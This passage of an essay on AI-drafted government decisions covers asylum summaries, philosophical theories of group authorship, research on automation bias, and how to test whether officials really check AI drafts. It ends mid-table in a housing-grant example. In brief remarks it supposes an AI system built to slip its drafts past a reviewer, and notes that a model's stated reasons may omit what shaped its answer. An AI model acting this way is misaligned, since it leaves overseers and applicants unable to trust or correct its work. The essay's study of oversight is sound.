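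People claiming asylum in Britain have few ways to find out whether AI was used in their cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaigning report from October 2026, found that the Home Office still does not tell claimants when it uses AI to summarise their interviews, and has refused to release the instructions it gives the model. A legal opinion commissioned by the group concluded that the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness and data protection, according to EIN. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information.

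That answer covers who decides, but not what the caseworkers know when they decide. According to Open Rights Group, specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed, compared with the 9% that specialists removed in the pilot. The two checks may have used different standards, but the 22% failure rate gives caseworkers no reason to trust a summary they haven't compared with the transcript. Illingworth also points out that claimants may correct their interview record but may not see the summary. The judge in the Moroccan case could search for the policy note because the refusal letter gave its date, but if a summary had left out the husband's threats, the letter might have given the judge nothing to search for.

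## Group agents, proxies and the authorship of joint decisions

An asylum refusal can draw on an interviewer's record, a researcher's country note, a caseworker's assessment and, in Britain, an AI summary. If each contributor supplies only a part, nobody may have judged the whole case. Philosophers have long asked how something several people do can be a single act, and whose act it is. They mostly had parliaments, companies and committees in mind, and their answers diverge once one contributor is a machine.

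### Actors and authors

Thomas Hobbes gave an influential answer in 1651, in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. Quentin Skinner points out in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007) that the chapter has no counterpart in the earlier versions of Hobbes's political theory. Hobbes took his terms from the theatre and from property. An actor speaks or acts in somebody's name, and the author is whoever owns those words and actions, as a landlord owns a house. If an ambassador signs a treaty with the king's authority, the ambassador is the actor and the king is the author, and the king must keep the treaty as if he had signed it himself.

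Hobbes uses "author" to mean the person to whom words or actions are attributed, who, unlike a playwright, need not have written or even read the words. A king owns a treaty, and is its author in this sense, because he gave his ambassador the right to conclude it, even if nothing in the treaty rests on the king's own judgment.

The actor binds the author only within the limits of the commission. Someone who pretends to have authority binds nobody else, "there being no author but himself". The retired inspector who refuses a grant on the city's letterhead is in this position.

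Hobbes thought almost anything can be represented. A rector can act for a church and an overseer for a bridge. But a bridge cannot be an author, because it cannot give anyone authority. The overseer's authority comes from whoever owns or governs the bridge. Children and people who have lost their reason cannot be authors either, though Hobbes seems to make an exception for those who later gain or recover reason and judge what was done to be reasonable. This resembles adoption, since a person comes to own an act by judging it afterwards.

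Hobbes held that inanimate things, such as a bridge, cannot be authors, so he would reject the idea that an AI system is the author of a refusal. On his view, the housing officer is an actor and the citizens are the authors. He argued that a multitude becomes one person only because one representative acts for all of them with the consent of each, and that they remain "many authors" of what the representative does. An AI-drafted refusal would then have thousands of authors who have never heard of the applicant. This explains why the refusal is binding, but it doesn't identify who judged the case.

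### What makes a decision the group's own

The American philosopher Peter French looked for the judgment in the organisation itself. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), he argued that a company can have its own intentions because it has an internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which sets everyone's role and rank, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's, many of them in its policies. French requires only that members fill their positions and follow the rules. Suppose a board votes to open a mine, but one director has taken a bribe and another is doing the chairman a favour. If the board followed its procedure and the mine fits established policy, French can say that the company opened it for its own reasons, even if neither director acted for those reasons.

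By this standard, a refusal is the municipality's own if the competent officer approved it under the rules, even without reading it, and it carries out the grant policy. A draft that misapplies the policy would fail the second condition, so the municipality would not have refused for its own reasons, even though organ theory still attributes the defective act to it. The standard's weak point is its reliance on the organisation chart, because many organisations decide things in ways that their charts don't show. The chart may list the housing officer as the person who decides grants when, in practice, the officer approves whatever the agent proposes.

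The British philosopher Margaret Gilbert bases a group's decision on a commitment among its members. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other has a right to object that a stranger walking alongside would not have, because the two have made a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone. On her account, developed since *On Social Facts* (1989), a committee refuses a grant when its members have openly shown that they are ready to commit themselves, as a body, to refusing it. A member who privately thinks the applicant deserved the money still owes it to the others not to undermine the refusal. In a large organisation, most members commit themselves only to accepting what certain people decide under certain rules.

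Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, requires less obligation and more coordination. In *Shared Agency* (2014), two people share an intention to paint a house when each intends that they paint it, and intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Their detailed plans must also be compatible, which they aren't if one wants the whole house red and the other wants it blue. All this must be common knowledge between them, and they must respond to each other as they work. They may have different reasons for painting, such as money for one and a prettier street for the other. A gangster who plans to travel to New York with his victim locked in the boot shares no intention with the victim, because he bypasses what the victim wants.

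For Bratman, a committee decides together if its members intend to do so and adjust to one another as they decide. An officer who approves drafts without reading them fails this test, whatever the software can do, because the officer does not respond to anything in the drafts.

Christian List and Philip Pettit think that a group can be an agent over and above such cooperation. In a strike, an example from List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), workers act together but each worker remains the agent. According to List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), a group agent must also have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Gierke explained the unity of an association by appeal to a living whole, but List and Pettit require only a structure that meets these conditions.

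List and Pettit's main argument that group agents are real is that economists cannot explain what firms do, or political scientists what states do, without treating them as pursuing goals in the light of beliefs. If an explanation needs a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify as a group agent, because treating them as one doesn't improve any explanation. Some philosophers remain unconvinced. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how individuals align their intentions.

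In List and Pettit's theory, members can also disagree deeply about what the group should do, as long as the group as a whole forms judgments and acts on them. The difficulty is keeping those judgments consistent.

### Three reviewers and one grant

Suppose that an applicant gets a housing grant if they are eligible and applied on time, and that three reviewers vote.

| | Eligible? | On time? | Pay the grant? |
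|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by holding that the applicant meets both conditions, that meeting both is enough, and that the applicant should get nothing. Pettit called this the discursive dilemma, and the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already described it in courts with several judges. If each reviewer tossed a fair coin for each condition, the pattern would appear in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9% of the time. It is presumably rarer in practice, because real reviewers look at the same file and agree more often.

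The reviewers can vote on each condition and let those votes decide the outcome. The municipality then pays the grant, although only Reviewer A would have paid it. If the reviewers vote directly on the outcome instead, the municipality refuses the grant but has trouble explaining why. It cannot say that the applicant was ineligible or late, because a majority rejected each of those claims.

An authority that must give reasons should therefore vote on the conditions, though this lets reviewers change the outcome by misreporting their views. Reviewer B, who is convinced that the application was late, can get it refused by pretending to find the applicant ineligible, because the first condition then fails by two votes to one.

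In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can do all of the following: handle every consistent combination of individual judgments, give members equal weight, settle each question by the same rule using only the members' answers to that question, and always produce complete and consistent judgments for the group. To stay consistent, a group will sometimes have to hold a view that does not match its members' views on that question.

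A group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. If the grant had a third condition, that the home lie within the municipality, each of the three reviewers could find a different condition unmet. Each condition would then pass by two votes to one, and the municipality would pay a grant that all three reviewers would have refused. The decision would still rest on human judgments, since two reviewers would have found each condition met.

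### When two of the reviewers are AI agents

The municipality now replaces two of the three reviewers with AI agents that return the same findings, and has the remaining human sign the result. In the original case with two conditions, the signer's relation to the decision depends on which reviewer is the human and what they vote on.

| The human is | Vote on conditions: grant paid | Vote on outcome: grant refused |
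|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Agrees | Thinks the applicant should be paid |
| Reviewer B | Thinks the application was late | Agrees, because it was late |
| Reviewer C | Thinks the applicant is ineligible | Agrees, because the applicant is ineligible |

All six outcomes are the municipality's acts if the signer has the competence and approves them, but the signer agrees with only three. Reviewer A is in the worst position after losing a vote on the outcome, because the refusal would have gone out whatever A had found. If the other two reviewers were human, A could at least tell the applicant that two colleagues had studied the application and thought it failed. When they are AI agents, the only person who studied it thought it should succeed. A also cannot say which condition the applicant failed, because the agents disagree about that.

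Reviewer B's position is better when B signs a grant against B's own view. The eligibility condition would have failed without B's favorable finding, so B contributed a necessary judgment to a decision that B opposes, as committee members often do. Gilbert's explanation of why an outvoted member should stand by the result relies on what members owe each other. B owes nothing to two pieces of software, so B could have such a duty only to the municipality that set up the vote.

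The law may not recognise the vote. Software holds no office, so without legislation its findings are advice to the one reviewer who has legal authority to decide. A rule requiring the reviewer to follow the two agents would delegate the decision to them, but only in the loose sense in which an official can delegate to software.

The municipality might reply that three reviewers are more reliable than one. If each is right about a condition 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But two agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agree, they always form the majority, so the majority's accuracy falls to 90% and the human's vote never changes the result.

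### Acting through a proxy

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains institutional action without assuming that a group is an agent in its own right. His simplest case is a spokesperson. A group gives someone that role and a message to deliver, and the audience accepts that words spoken in the role commit the group. When the spokesperson delivers the message, the group has announced it. The role depends on shared acceptance, much as a piece of wood is a king in chess because both players treat it as one.

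On this account, an institution makes a decision when someone makes it in an authorised role, and both the institution's members and the people who deal with it accept the arrangement. The members contribute because their acceptance helps give the role its power, though they need not know what the proxy does. Ludwig (2017) says in *Proxy Agency* that even a new member who has never seen the rules can accept them by joining, as people accept contracts without reading the fine print. Proxies can also authorise other proxies, as when managers hire staff to act for the firm.

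Many proxies can choose what to do, and this affects what the principal, the person or group they act for, can be said to intend. An investor who lets a broker choose which shares to trade buys and sells shares through the broker. The investor intends to have their money managed, but does not intentionally buy the particular shares the broker picks. Similarly, if a club leaves hiring to its president, the members intend to hire staff, but not John Smith in particular.

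*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) builds on this account. A proxy's act consists of two events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution, and the principal is the author if the proxy stays within the power it received. A principal can authorise only what it may do itself, so nobody can authorise an estate agent to sell someone else's house. If a company tells its spokesperson to announce a policy and the spokesperson does so in insulting language, the company is the author of the announcement but perhaps not of the insult. It may still be responsible for the insult, much as an employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness without being its author.

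Like Hobbes, Garcia-Godinez calls the principal the author even when the proxy did all the thinking about the particular case. In that sense, an investor is the author of the trades that a broker chooses for them. If authorship means that a decision rests on one's own judgment and reasons, the broker is a better candidate.

### The comparison between groups and AI systems

List thinks theories of group agency can help us think about AI because groups and AI systems are alike. In his 2021 article, he describes a group agent as a kind of AI system that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. If a company can be responsible for what it does, he sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not be responsible too. It would need the ability to judge right and wrong and act on those judgments, the information required to make them, and control over its choices.

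Well-run companies meet these conditions partly through compliance departments and ethics committees. Companies are what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge their conduct with reasons and get reasons back. List did not claim that any AI system of 2021 was conversable. Today's models can discuss a refusal with an applicant at length, but that doesn't show they are conversable, because a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its answer.

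The replies focus on a difference between groups and AI systems that List concedes. A group is made up of people, and what it thinks and does depends on what they think and do, whereas people only cause an AI system to exist and to behave as it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, argues that this weakens the comparison. An institution can give some of its members more responsibility for what it does, and they accept it along with the position. Nobody has that relationship to an AI system, and developers may lose touch with a system that keeps changing after they sell it.

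The comment therefore rejects List's proposal that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system qualifies as a moral agent or someone takes over full responsibility for it. It argues that the first condition is too demanding, since a medical system could save many lives without being a moral agent. The second is unfair, it argues, because it closes the responsibility gap by putting the burden on someone who, by assumption, is not fully responsible for the harm. Insurance that pays without proof of fault could compensate the victims of medical AI instead. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, had already argued that companies and AI agents differ too much for corporate responsibility to be a suitable model. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites, deny that either robots or groups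 can be morally responsible.

The objection is convincing for an AI system that operates on its own. It is weaker for one that drafts decisions inside a municipality, where officials have accepted positions and the duties that come with them. But the charge of unfairness still applies. An officer's signature in effect makes the officer responsible for the draft, and someone who accepted a job deciding grants did not necessarily agree to take the blame for whatever an agent writes in eighty drafts a day.

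### Tool, proxy or fellow member

An official who signs an AI draft might be using a tool, acting through a proxy, or deciding together with a fellow member of the organisation. Whose judgment the decision expresses depends on which of these descriptions is right.

An AI system can still be a tool when the officer can't predict its output, since people use calculators because they don't know the answer. But the user of a calculator chooses the sum, and the rules of arithmetic determine the result. An officer who asks a system whether a household income of 2,310 euros exceeds the limit uses it in this way, and the conclusion is the officer's. In a hardship case, the officer may never have asked a particular question. The system selects which debts matter and decides how much weight to give them, and no rule determines the answer. It is still a tool in the sense that it has no duties of its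 own, so responsibility stays with people, but that doesn't mean the judgment it produced was theirs.

Describing the agent as a proxy would explain its latitude, but the description fails. If it were right, the officer would be like the investor, who intends to have the work done but does not intend each transaction. That would count against the officer's authorship, because the officer would have intentionally dealt with the day's applications without intentionally refusing this family for this reason. Garcia-Godinez holds that a proxy must be an agent who accepts the role and its responsibilities, which is why a dog cannot be its owner's proxy. An AI agent may pursue goals, and a company could make it print a statement of acceptance, but it cannot owe anyone compensation or lose its job. On Ludwig's account, the audience must also recognise the proxy's role, and most applicants do not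 know that an AI agent took part. Finally, the officer cannot pass on a power that the law does not allow the officer to delegate.

The officer does act as the municipality's proxy. The municipality authorised the officer to decide grants, applicants recognise that role, and the officer can answer for their own performance in it. The AI agent is outside this relation, like a reference book that the officer consults.

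Whether the officer and the AI agent could both be members of one group agent depends on the theory. French could give the AI agent a place on the organisation chart. List and Pettit could count it as part of the structure that forms the municipality's judgments, whatever that structure is made of. Gilbert would presumably exclude it, because members of a joint commitment have obligations to each other and can rebuke each other. Bratman's conditions fall in between. A system that holds a plan, adjusts it to the officer's objections and leaves room for the officer's part of the work comes closer to sharing an intention than a form letter does. A system built to get its drafts past the officer with as little resistance as possible resembles Bratman's gangster more than his painter.

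Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, accepts that groups can have both human and AI members. He thinks such a group can be culpable because its human members understand moral matters. But a group is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply that understanding to the act, which requires its human members to play an appropriate part in bringing the act about. A housing department with an excellent ethics committee would therefore not be culpable for an AI agent's cruel refusal if no human in the department had a chance to consider the case.

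Storrs-Fox objects to holding only the humans in the group responsible, because the humans may not form a group by themselves. The left-handed employees of a company don't have goals as a group or act together, and they would not start to if AI agents replaced all the right-handed ones. This is a good argument for blaming the whole organisation, but it does not require the software to be a member. A municipality's filing system and voting rules also affect what it decides, and nobody calls them members. The AI agent does more than a filing system, so it is better to call it part of the structure that produces judgments and to reserve membership for those who can accept a role and answer for it.

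### Institutions whose members have judged nothing

An institution can be the author of a decision that none of its members would have made. The clearest example is the panel with three conditions, where all three reviewers wanted to refuse the grant. The municipality paid it because it had found each condition met and had decided in advance that meeting them was enough. The judgment and the reasons belong to the municipality rather than to any reviewer, although each reviewer can explain a part of them.

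A fixed program gives a similar result in a different way, because the council judges the rule in advance and each refusal applies it. But the council has not judged the facts of any household, so if the program reads the wrong payslip, the resulting finding is not based on the council's judgment.

The unread hardship refusal is a harder case. List and Pettit's test is whether the structure as a whole represents the facts, pursues the municipality's goals and acts accordingly. A philosopher who follows them could argue that a department with an accurate AI agent, regular tests and a working complaints office does all this, perhaps better than a tired officer. The institution would then be an author even though no human in it had judged the case. List's three kinds of hardware (biological, electronic and social) already allow for mixtures. It would also be arbitrary to accept a group judgment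 that no member holds, as in the case of the three reviewers, but reject one merely because a machine contributed to it.

The cases differ in what the group's judgment consists of, so the distinction between them is not so arbitrary. The reviewers' findings were judgments by people who had looked at the evidence and were willing to stand by what they found. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that a group's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members, but it does not follow that a group can be responsible when its members contribute nothing. In the unread refusal, the AI agent found the facts, chose the considerations and weighed them. The municipality had told it only to take account of hardship, which left open nearly everything in dispute.

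The answer also depends on whether the institution can respond to an objection. Suppose the applicant writes that her debts arose from her son's funeral. If an official reconsiders the refusal in light of this and either pays the grant or explains why the debts still don't qualify, the municipality then has a judgment of its own, even if it had none when it sent the first letter. If the complaint goes back to the same AI agent and another officer approves the reply unread, the municipality has produced more reasons, but no one in it has considered whether they are good ones. A strict functionalist can still call the municipality the author of the refusal. That would not make the officer who signed it an author, and the applicant would still have no one who had considered the funeral debts and could be persuaded to change their mind.

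## Whether people who sign AI drafts really check them

An officer has to read the application itself, not just the draft, to weigh a detail such as a son's funeral in a hardship claim. There is little direct evidence on how often signers do this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of how AI could flag mistakes in American food benefits, has to assume that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on AI and judges and found substantial gaps in the evidence on how judges respond to AI advice. The better experiments mostly involve law students and doctors, and the best records of review at work come from programmers.

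### Court files with and without AI

The experiment closest to official decision-making concerns default judgments, which a court gives when the defendant does not respond to a claim. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 requests a year for such judgments in debt cases. They spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages 55 pages and they have to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) began by auditing a sample of 92 requests. Six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment, such as a claim made too late, but the court had rejected none of the 92. Its staff had reviewed them by hand, so hurried approval also happens without AI drafts.

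The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 files to review, with at most ten minutes per file. A randomly chosen group also saw a language model's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They rejected 82% of the cases with the most serious defects, compared with 73% for the unaided students, although only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved such a defect. They caught most of the model's mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly.

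The tool's design probably explains part of this success. It showed the student one legal question at a time with the relevant quotation beside it, whereas the housing officer receives a finished letter and a button. A municipality could copy the design by having its agent list each finding with the page that supports it and having the officer confirm each one. The officer would still need more time, since the students had up to ten minutes per file.

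### Citations that support a wrong answer

A quotation or citation can also make a wrong draft more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

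In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and these cases matter most to someone who receives a wrong draft. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the model's answer persuasive may have judged its sources generously, so the citations may not have caused the change of mind. The result is still worrying for official letters, which routinely cite policies and documents.

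### How strong is automation bias?

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and some later experiments found very large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Part of the fall may come from the loss of correct help rather than from bad advice.

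*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much milder result from a randomised trial. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting its error made a pathologist less accurate in only 12. Doctors in both studies could see the original image, so access to the evidence does not explain the difference. The studies used different tasks and ways of counting, and the AI error rates were 30% for the mammogram suggestions after the first ten and 2.3% for the pathology system. No single figure for automation bias can therefore be applied to a housing office.

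*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice to physicians, notes that people can become more likely to accept an AI's remaining errors when it is highly accurate. An officer who has found no mistakes in 49 drafts, for example, has little reason to expect one in the fiftieth.

Older experiments with public officials found less deference to machines than the term "automation bias" suggests. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants did not follow the prediction more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In one experiment, ordinary citizens were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called selective adherence.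 They did not find this pattern among 1,345 participants in a later experiment with civil servants, which took place shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These experiments do not show that officials resist bad advice, since officials may defer equally to experts and algorithms. The results also may not apply to AI drafts, because a prediction leaves the official more work than a finished refusal does. The same limit applies to Dyevre's finding that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

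In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the earlier research. He surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight they require, so the policies give false reassurance and help to justify flawed systems. The Los Angeles experiment counts against the broadest version of this argument. Students with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant. But Green's criticism still applies wherever an authority requires a reviewer and never tests whether the reviewer catches errors. Spatola reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

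### Does it help to decide first?

Some judges form a view before they ask AI for a draft. In a survey of 112 American federal judges reported by Minnesota Lawyer (2026), more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once. Judge Rodriguez of Texas, who co-wrote the study, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, after he has decided the case.

Experiments give only limited support to the practice of having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues had every physician do this, and the physicians still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. They also did not adopt the model's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong. The study can't show whether the order made a difference, because no physician saw the model's answer first. Everett and colleagues varied the order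 in a randomised trial of diagnosis, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. Doctors who used the AI diagnosed better than those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

Deciding before reading the AI's draft can also entrench a hasty view. Frontline officials trust AI recommendations more when they confirm the officials' own professional judgment, according to *'Just like I thought'* (2023). An officer who has misread a payslip may therefore readily accept a draft that contains the same mistake.

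The best reason for recording a provisional view is that it shows how far the drafts sway the officer. Suppose an officer records an outcome in 100 hardship cases before opening the drafts, the draft differs in 30 of them, and the officer switches to the draft's outcome in 28 of those. The municipality then knows that the drafts largely determine the results. To find out whether the results improved, it would need someone to establish the right answers independently.

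### What happens when output rises

The most optimistic evidence comes from places where AI raised output without visible loss of quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had told them to double their output with AI. Active developers went from proposing an average of 21.2 code changes a month to 44.3. The share of reverts, which undo a change after it has gone into the product, did not rise with AI use, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

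Human review nevertheless declined. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company's reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to divide among more changes.

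Other programming data show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that humans at 224 organisations typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source contributions by a human working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

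The stable share of reverts is weaker evidence for a housing office than for a software company. Bad code often makes a test fail or a customer complain, and a programmer can then undo it. A wrongful refusal causes no malfunction at the municipality, and the applicant who bears the loss may not know that the letter is wrong. Someone who receives too much money is unlikely to complain. Even for software, He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain. The decline in review is easier to apply to official decisions, because officers' attention is also limited.

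A field experiment in Pakistan comes closer to testing binding decisions. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. A district with the median share of judges in the fully trained group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals per resolved case did not rise. An AI evaluator, which the researchers had checked against the ratings of two Pakistani lawyers, compared each judge's earlier and later opinions blind. It rated the later one better about 59% of the time for judges with access and training, compared with 42% in the control group.

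In the chat logs, nearly 60% of the judges' prompts to the assistant asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the assistant to assess the right decision, produce reasoning or write an order without substantial input. These are shares of prompts, not of decisions, and the logs do not record how carefully the judges checked the answers. Appeals are also an incomplete measure of error, because a losing party needs money and some idea of what went wrong to appeal. It may not be clear for several years whether higher courts overturn more of these rulings.

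### Thirty overrides in two offices

Authorities that want to show that their officers think for themselves can often cite the share of drafts that officers reject. That share is very weak evidence unless we also know how many drafts were wrong. In this invented example, two offices each process 1,000 drafts and override 30 of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 30 |
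| Wrong drafts caught | 20 | 30 |
| Correct drafts overturned | 10 | 0 |
| Total overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong drafts signed | 30 | 0 |

Both offices have an override rate of 3%, but 40 applicants receive a wrong decision in Office A and none do in Office B. Office A signs 30 of its 50 wrong drafts and replaces 10 correct drafts with wrong decisions. An officer who rejected 30 of Office A's drafts at random would have the same 3% rate and would catch one or two of the 50 errors on average.

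Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 30 to 10, the system may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking the drafts. A rate of zero is also inconclusive. In Los Angeles, a court rejected none of 92 requests, and only an audit of the files showed that it should have rejected six.

Edits are slightly better evidence of checking, since an officer who rewrites a sentence has at least read it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. This is good evidence that professionals do not send whatever they receive. But an officer can make many edits to soften the tone of a refusal without checking the income on which the refusal depends.

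### How to measure review

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how well officers check drafts. The municipality puts drafts with known mistakes among the real ones, counts how many the officers catch, and withdraws the ones they miss before those reach an applicant. If each office in the example planted 50 errors like its real ones, Office A would catch about 20 and Office B all 50. A small test can mislead, because an officer who catches 74% of errors in the long run would still catch all ten in a test of ten about one time in 20. The municipality also needs to include drafts it knows are correct, to measure how often officers overturn good ones.

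The results of a test of whether officers check drafts depend heavily on which errors the drafts contain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes tests with drafts that contained one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or one with two digits transposed. The reviewer was a language model, so its scores do not predict how people would perform. It caught none of the errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People who could not look anything up would also miss an error if it was plausible. For example, transposing two digits turns a monthly income of 2,031 euros, which is below a limit of 2,100, into 2,301, which is above it, and rereading the draft will not reveal the mistake. A fair test should also include drafts that omit a decisive record, since these are the hardest for an officer to catch.

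Time per file can rule out a careful review but cannot prove one. Nobody reads 55 pages in 11 seconds, but an officer can leave a file open during lunch. Averages also hide how officers divide their time between cases. An officer who spends 30 minutes on each of ten hard cases and about two minutes on each of 70 easy ones has the same average as an officer who spends five and a half minutes on every case, and is probably doing a better job. A log of the records the officer opened is more informative than the time spent, particularly if it shows the officer looked at the payslip before approving a refusal based on income.

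Blind second decisions measure how often signed decisions are wrong. Another officer decides a random sample of the cases from the full evidence, without seeing the draft or the first officer's decision. A sample of 200 from Office A would contain about eight wrong decisions, and one from Office B would contain none. The second officer must be able to consult records that the agent never opened, or both officers may make the same mistake.

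Second officers also make mistakes, which could hide a difference of eight cases. The assistants who set the correct answers in the Los Angeles study spent 14 minutes on a case and followed written guidelines, yet they agreed only 88% to 97% of the time on five of the seven requirements. Worledge and colleagues therefore took the majority answer of three reviewers. In hardship claims, even a majority answer may reflect only a reasonable disagreement between officers. Blind decisions work best where the law allows only one answer, and elsewhere they mainly reveal how much the outcome depends on which officer decides.

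An employer can also question officers about their work, though courts rarely let applicants question them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes audits of human understanding for AI research, and a municipality could adopt the idea. A supervisor might pick one of yesterday's refusals and ask the officer which finding decided it and where the evidence was. Officers who know about such audits may read drafts more carefully, which is useful but makes the results less representative of their usual work.

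The municipality can repeat these tests at different workloads. Suppose the housing officer catches 19 of 20 planted errors in a month with 20 drafts a day, but only 9 of 20 in a month with 80 a day. If the cases and errors were equally difficult in both months, the workload is the most likely cause, and assigning fewer drafts would help applicants more than reprimanding the officer.

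## What authorship requires when an agent does the work

An officer who catches every error a supervisor plants in AI drafts may still have had no part in most of the choices behind those drafts. When a human clerk drafts a refusal, the officer can usually read the file the clerk worked from. An AI agent may decide what goes into the file, which question to answer, and which possible outcomes to discard before anyone sees them. It may also hand parts of the work to other agents.

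The signer therefore sees only the end of a chain of choices. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes this effect in hiring. If an AI ranking determines who gets an interview, the manager who makes the final choice exercises real judgment, but only over the candidates who remain. No human sees the others, so the manager can't reconsider them. The housing officer sees every applicant, but may never see some of the records or possible outcomes.

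### The choices behind one refusal

Suppose a woman applies for a housing grant. The scheme limits monthly household income to 2,100 euros but allows an exception for hardship. A coordinating agent asks a second agent for all income at her address. The second agent finds her wage of 1,850 euros and her adult son's wage of 460. A third agent adds them up and drafts a refusal because the total of 2,310 euros is over the limit. The population register shows that the son moved out in the spring, but no agent checked it. The woman's letter mentions debts, but the coordinating agent considered the hardship exception and dropped it because she had not ticked the box for it.

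The error is hard to locate because each agent did roughly what its instructions required. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) warns of harm that emerges from a combination of steps rather than from any single identifiable decision.

The table lists the choices that led to the refusal. Approval here covers a choice if the officer could judge it from the draft on the screen.

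| Choice | Who or what made it | Does approval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limit at 2,100 euros | The council | No, the officer must apply it |
| Choose the model and its instructions | Managers and the supplier | No |
| Treat the case as a question of income | Coordinating agent | Only if the officer asks what else the scheme allows |
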